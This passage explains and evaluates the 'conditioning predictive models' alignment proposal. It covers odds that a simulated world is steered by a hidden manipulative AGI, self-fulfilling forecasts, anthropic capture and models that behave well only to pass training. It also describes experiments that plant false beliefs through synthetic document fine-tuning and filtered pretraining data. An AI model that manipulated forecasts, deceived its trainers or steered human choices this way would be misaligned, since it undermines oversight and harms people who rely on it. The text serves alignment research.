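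Correlation can also change the best way to divide the two-step plan. With n = 0.9, a simulation of the easy step is natural with probability 0.890 and one of the hard step with probability 0.474. If the risks are independent, both are natural with probability 0.422, which is lower than the 0.448 for a joint simulation. At the highest possible correlation, the easy simulation is natural whenever the hard one is, so separate simulations would succeed with probability 0.474 and do better than the joint one.

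Hubinger and colleagues also consider running the same question several times and taking the majority answer. With three independent runs at 5% risk each, the chance that at least two are manipulated is only 0.7%. Independence helps here because perfectly correlated runs would all fail together, leaving the risk at 5%. But voting is useful only if a manipulated run does no harm when it is outvoted. A single run could do harm if, for instance, the model predicts that a malign AI would try to hack the computers it is running on.

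### Why one run's output cannot simply start the next

Parallel runs cannot supply a long sequence of discoveries that build on one another. Hubinger and colleagues warn against trying to get one by asking for five years of research, putting it in a new prompt as if it existed today, and asking for five more. They point out that a year's worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Suppose the chance of five years' progress appearing at once in a natural world is one in a thousand. With n = 0.9, the next simulation then has less than a 1% chance of being natural. Each further round adds more unexplained research to the prompt and makes the starting condition even less likely.

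This compounds only up to a point, since the model may eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model wrote the earlier research. The next run would still not be safe, because the model might expect such a predictor to be misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model with goals of its own could choose its early answers to make the later ones easier to predict.

This also limits a two-step plan that simulates each step separately. The calculation assumes that the second prompt does not need the results of the first simulation. If it does, the researchers have to include those results in the condition, which makes the condition less probable. Simulating both steps together avoids the problem, since the people in the simulated world can build on their own work.

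Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most forms of factored cognition, in which many solvers answer small parts of a question and pass their answers on, do not suit predictive models. Training the model on the combined answers would not help either, because it would teach the model to predict text written by AIs. They think imitative amplification, where a person answers questions with the help of copies of a model and developers train the model to imitate the result, may be an exception. A model that predicted the outcome of this training would only give the developers an answer they were going to get anyway, but sooner. But if the model began to predict a malign superintelligence at any stage, the error could carry over to later stages.

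The remaining option is to run separate simulations, each conditioned on something fairly likely, and have humans combine the results. To help decide how to divide the work, they can also ask the model to predict how future researchers would divide the problem.

Acting on the results can make later simulations less safe. If people repeatedly do strange things on a model's advice, the world looks stranger, and a model whose data include these actions will assign a higher probability to a hidden AGI existing. Later conditions then have to be milder to be equally safe. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a few actions with broad effects to many with narrow ones.

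## How has the proposal fared since 2022?

"Conditioning Predictive Models" (Hubinger et al., 2023) expanded the post's strategy into a general argument for using predictive models safely. It kept the limit on improbable conditions, crediting the post for it, but dropped two assumptions the strategy had relied on: that the model ignores the effects of its own predictions, and that it cannot consider whether its world is a simulation.

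In the paper, Hubinger and colleagues also worry about any powerful AI that might have written the predicted text, whereas the post considers only manipulative AGIs. They had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, and the model ended by attributing the article to an AI writer. When they asked about the author at the start of the article, the model gave the name Sophia instead. OpenAI had also tuned this model to follow instructions, which may explain the first answer, so the example is weak evidence. Still, a model trained on more AI-written text should predict AI authors more often.

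### Safe only where the future was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues concede that predicting the future does not by itself reduce overall risk, so they look for conditions that make the predicted future safer than the real one. They mainly propose conditioning on an event that slows AI development, such as a disaster at the chip factories. Whether this works depends on n, the model's initial probability of a natural world. Suppose that half of natural worlds produce a misaligned AGI during the simulated period, that one natural world in ten suffers the disaster, and that the disaster cuts the risk of a misaligned AGI to 5%. With n = 0.99, the condition raises the chance of a safe simulation from 0.50 to 0.86. With n = 0.9, the chance is 0.45 with or without the condition, because the possibility that a hidden AGI faked the disaster cancels the gain.

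A different answer accepts that the predicted world contains advanced AIs and tries to make them trustworthy. The prompt might report that every major laboratory had adopted one promising way of building them. A simulated world can also have more coordination, openness and adversarial testing than ours, which is an advantage over simply using the method directly. The prompt might add news reports that the method worked. These raise the probability that it did if the model already gave it some chance of working, but if the model gave it none, they instead raise the probability of a mistake or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues see this approach mostly as a backstop, since they don't think anyone has a good enough method to name in the prompt.

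They also suggest asking the model what to condition on. Humans are more likely to make progress on that narrower question than to solve alignment fully, so the model is less likely to predict an AI author. However, the predicted researchers might conclude that no safe method exists, and a laboratory that had used up its lead building a predictive model would learn this too late.

### Predictions that make themselves true

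Training does not ensure that the model expects no human to read its output, although the post assumed it would. The model learns from text that its predictions could not have affected, so training neither rewards nor penalises it for considering the effects of its predictions.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices for investors who act on its forecasts. If it forecasts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. In general, let f(p) be the probability of an event once people have heard the forecast p. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, and more than one value of p may satisfy this.

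If a bank's depositors read the model's forecasts, a forecast can affect whether they start a run. For example, a run might follow a 50% forecast half the time, while a 95% forecast might frighten depositors so much that a run follows 95% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the usual training objective penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average penalty is 1 bit for the 50% forecast and 0.29 bits for the 95% forecast, so a model that chose its forecasts to minimise the penalty would give the 95% forecast.

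On a larger scale, the same preference favours whatever makes the world more predictable, including people's deaths, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People could refuse to act on forecasts that look bad, but this would at most favour futures that look good to them. It might not even do that, because people sometimes do better by acting on a bad forecast, as when an investor hears that a price will fall and sells.

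One could make the post's assumption a condition by describing a world where people ignore the model's output, but this would raise the odds of manipulation because people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor. Other predictors in that world might also forecast what the model would have said, and people might read those forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that the predicted world must contain no powerful AI, even if it is harmless. In the example with n = 0.9 and a one-in-ten condition, 90 natural worlds and 100 manipulated ones meet the condition. If a third of the 90 contain powerful but harmless AIs, the chance of an acceptable simulation falls from 0.47 to 0.32.

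Asking the model only about the past would help, since a forecast cannot change what has already happened. However, the model may condition on one later fact, that somebody built it, and so assign more probability to histories that lead to its creation.

*The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024) describes another approach, asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. Each forecast takes the response as given, so it can't come true by provoking that response. Hudson, who also worked on the 2023 paper, acknowledges that this creates new problems. One is that people can check only the forecast for the response they choose, so the model could misstate the others and thereby steer the choice.

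### A model that takes its data for a simulation

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "anthropic capture" for the danger that a model concludes its training data came from a simulation. The model would then try to predict what the simulation's owners do next, so a future AI could influence it by running many such simulations. Conditioning the model on something improbable increases the danger, because a simulation's owners can easily arrange a remarkable coincidence.

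In the odds calculation, this adds a second group of worlds that can match any condition. Suppose that of 1,000 worlds, 850 are natural, 100 contain a hidden AGI and 50 are simulations. A condition that one in ten natural worlds meets leaves 85 of them and all 150 others, so the chance that a remaining world is natural is 0.36. Training only on older text might reduce the hidden AGIs to 10, but it would not reduce the number of simulations. With the total still at 1,000 worlds, the chance would rise to 0.61, compared with 0.91 if the model also gave simulations no probability.

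A model with a fixed assumption about where its data come from, such as certain websites between certain dates, would avoid the problem because that assumption rules out simulated websites. But a model that searches over every possible source of its data will include simulations automatically. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that prompts or ordinary training can determine which kind of model a developer gets. They think developers would need tools for inspecting the model's internals to be confident which kind they have.

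This also weakens one of their main arguments for predictive models, which is that a predictor's simple goal should make deception less likely. A model that already has a good picture of the world needs little more to aim at predicting text, whereas satisfying human preferences is a complicated goal. Training for a complicated goal may favour a model that has a simpler goal of its own and behaves well only to get through training. But a fixed idea of the data source complicates the predictor's goal too. They concede that a power-seeking model could do without such a fixed idea, since it could work out while running which predictions would serve it best.

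### The limit of human ability

Conditioning cannot safely produce work beyond the ability of any conceivable group of humans, because such work implies an AI author whatever the prompt says about the world. Hubinger and colleagues set the upper limit at what very capable people could achieve together under perfect conditions in, for example, five years. They hope the first models powerful enough to transform the world will fall below this limit and can help align their successors. They consider conditioning the safest known way to use a language model for human-level and slightly superhuman work.

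Predicting humans also has a drawback below the limit. A model that reasons in writing does best if it divides a problem to suit its own strengths, but a predicted human would divide it to suit human strengths. The prompt could describe a researcher with the same strengths as the model, but the model might then infer that the researcher is an AI. The prompt could instead describe a researcher dividing the problem for an AI, but then the predicted world must contain one.

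### Does anyone know which condition a prompt imposes?

Hudson wrote in April 2024 that reactions to the paper had been mostly positive, but its ideas had largely not caught on and even most of its authors had moved on to other work. Hudson partly blamed the paper's length and thought the arguments were as strong as ever.

A commenter on Hudson's post accepted that language models might generalise somewhat as if they were conditioning, but called the safety proposal "extremely dubious". The commenter argued that it would do better than ordinary training from human feedback only if models generalised almost exactly as predictors and users understood which condition a prompt imposes. People who just try prompts until the output improves don't have that understanding, so they are doing more or less the same thing as training from feedback.

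Trying prompts in this way can be dangerous by the post's own arithmetic, because choosing the best output in effect adds a very demanding condition. Suppose that each of 100 prompts has an independent 1% chance of drawing on a manipulated world. If an automatic grader keeps only the most impressive output, and a manipulative AGI can always write the most impressive one, the grader will keep the AGI's output with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

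Training from feedback can have the same effect. Developers reward outputs that people approve of, and often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original predictions. In the ideal case, this training ends with

P(text after training) ∝ P(text before) × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward for the text and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the exponential in place of the likelihood. Suppose that approved text earns a reward of 1 and other text 0, and that a manipulative AGI always wins approval while humans win it one time in ten. With n = 0.9, the share of text from natural worlds falls to 0.67 when β is 0.5. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 0.47, the same as for an explicit one-in-ten condition.

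In a comment on the 2023 work, Hudson noted that real training only approaches this result after enough steps, and that nobody had determined how quickly language models approach it. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning might turn the model into something other than a predictor, in which case none of their methods for making it safe would apply.

In an online reply to a reader, a member of Hubinger's group said that the model need not literally infer hidden causes from a prompt, and that describing it this way was only a way of thinking about predictors. But the post's odds are right only if the model's output is what it would be if the model had inferred those causes.

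The paper's tests support the commenter's doubt about prompts. The post's sample prompt asks for a survey of research up to 2030. The survey is useful only if the model predicts what people will write in 2030, rather than what someone in 2022 would write while pretending it was 2030. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. They tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They suggested training on text in date order, so that the model always predicts later documents from earlier ones, or labelling every training document with its true date and web address.

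A model may also detect that a long prompt is invented and predict how its writer would have continued it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can reliably hide that a prompt is invented, because some features of the real world are much easier to check than to fake. They would prefer a model that detects that it has been given a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the prompt were true.

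The commenter under *The Case for Predictive Models* raised two further problems. A model may need to understand that it is an AI to work well, which conflicts with predicting a human. A model that notices it is an AI might also drop to GPT-3.5's level of performance, presumably because its training data include text written by AIs at that level.

The commenter also objected to the delay. If GPT-6, then hypothetical, could speed up safety research tenfold when used most effectively, laboratories that relied on conditioning alone might have to wait for the same benefit until GPT-8, which would be more capable and so more dangerous.

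Hudson mostly agreed about the models of the time, but expected larger ones to arrive anyway, bringing manipulated observations and self-fulfilling predictions. Hudson also expected training from feedback to become riskier with these models, because deception would be more plausible, and wanted to prepare for these dangers whatever people used the models for. This is a good reason to study predictive models, but it does not show that conditioning would work better than feedback.

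### Planting invented facts in present models

More recent experiments test whether invented text changes what a model treats as true. In one method, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many news articles, textbook passages and other documents that presuppose a false claim, and researchers then train another model further on them.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) started with poor documents that contradicted the invented facts in places, supported them only vaguely and had placeholders instead of names. The researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to improve different features of the documents, and compared the effects. Consistency and direct support for the facts mattered most. Realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions making the claims had little effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened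 belief in the facts somewhat.

These findings bear on the post's assumption that a model treats a document as evidence about the world that produced it. A good predictor should treat an unfilled placeholder as strong evidence that somebody made the document up. If models overlook such signs, the press statements in a prompt may not need to be very convincing, and the model would be less likely to infer that an AGI had forged them. But the odds calculation would describe such a model poorly, because it assumes that the model weighs the possible sources. The findings may also not carry over to prompts, since the researchers planted these facts by training.

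*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a closer test, using something close to the "omniscient narrator" that Lucassen and Hubinger had wondered about. The researchers put false facts in a marked block at the start of a prompt, followed by a document that assumes they are true, and trained a model to predict the document but not the block. They used roughly 200 to 500 documents per fact, so that the model would learn to treat whatever the block contains as true. For comparison, they trained 25 other models in the usual way, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

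The specially trained model stuck to the facts in its prompt better than the original model did. But its belief was weaker than that of the 25 models, and it abandoned a fact when the other party in a longer conversation disputed it.

A model that gives way in an argument is less of a problem for the post's strategy than for a chatbot, because nobody argues with a model that is writing a survey paper. The original model's result is more worrying, because the strategy relies on prompting a model that has had no such training. A prompt full of consistent invented evidence might still work better than one that simply states a fact.

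### Changing what models read about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an intervention much like the data filtering that Lucassen and Hubinger suggested, but measures how the trained models behave. Researchers trained models on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. They used a blocklist to remove text about AI from some models' training data. For other models, they added synthetic documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the training text.

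Models trained on less text about AI showed less misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about misaligned AIs to the training data raised the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions from 45% to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned behaviour far more than only filtering out text about AI.

The study does not measure n. A model could behave well as an assistant and still assign a high probability to a hidden AGI existing in the world it predicts. But training text about AIs could plausibly affect both the model's behavior and that probability. If it does, developers who want safer simulations might do better to add such text than to remove it. A blocklist that removes text about AI would also remove much of the alignment research that the model needs to build on.

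The added text would need to make a hidden, manipulative AGI less plausible. Stories about helpful AIs might instead lead the model to expect more powerful AIs of every kind in the worlds it predicts. Even harmless AIs could bring back the problem of self-fulfilling predictions.
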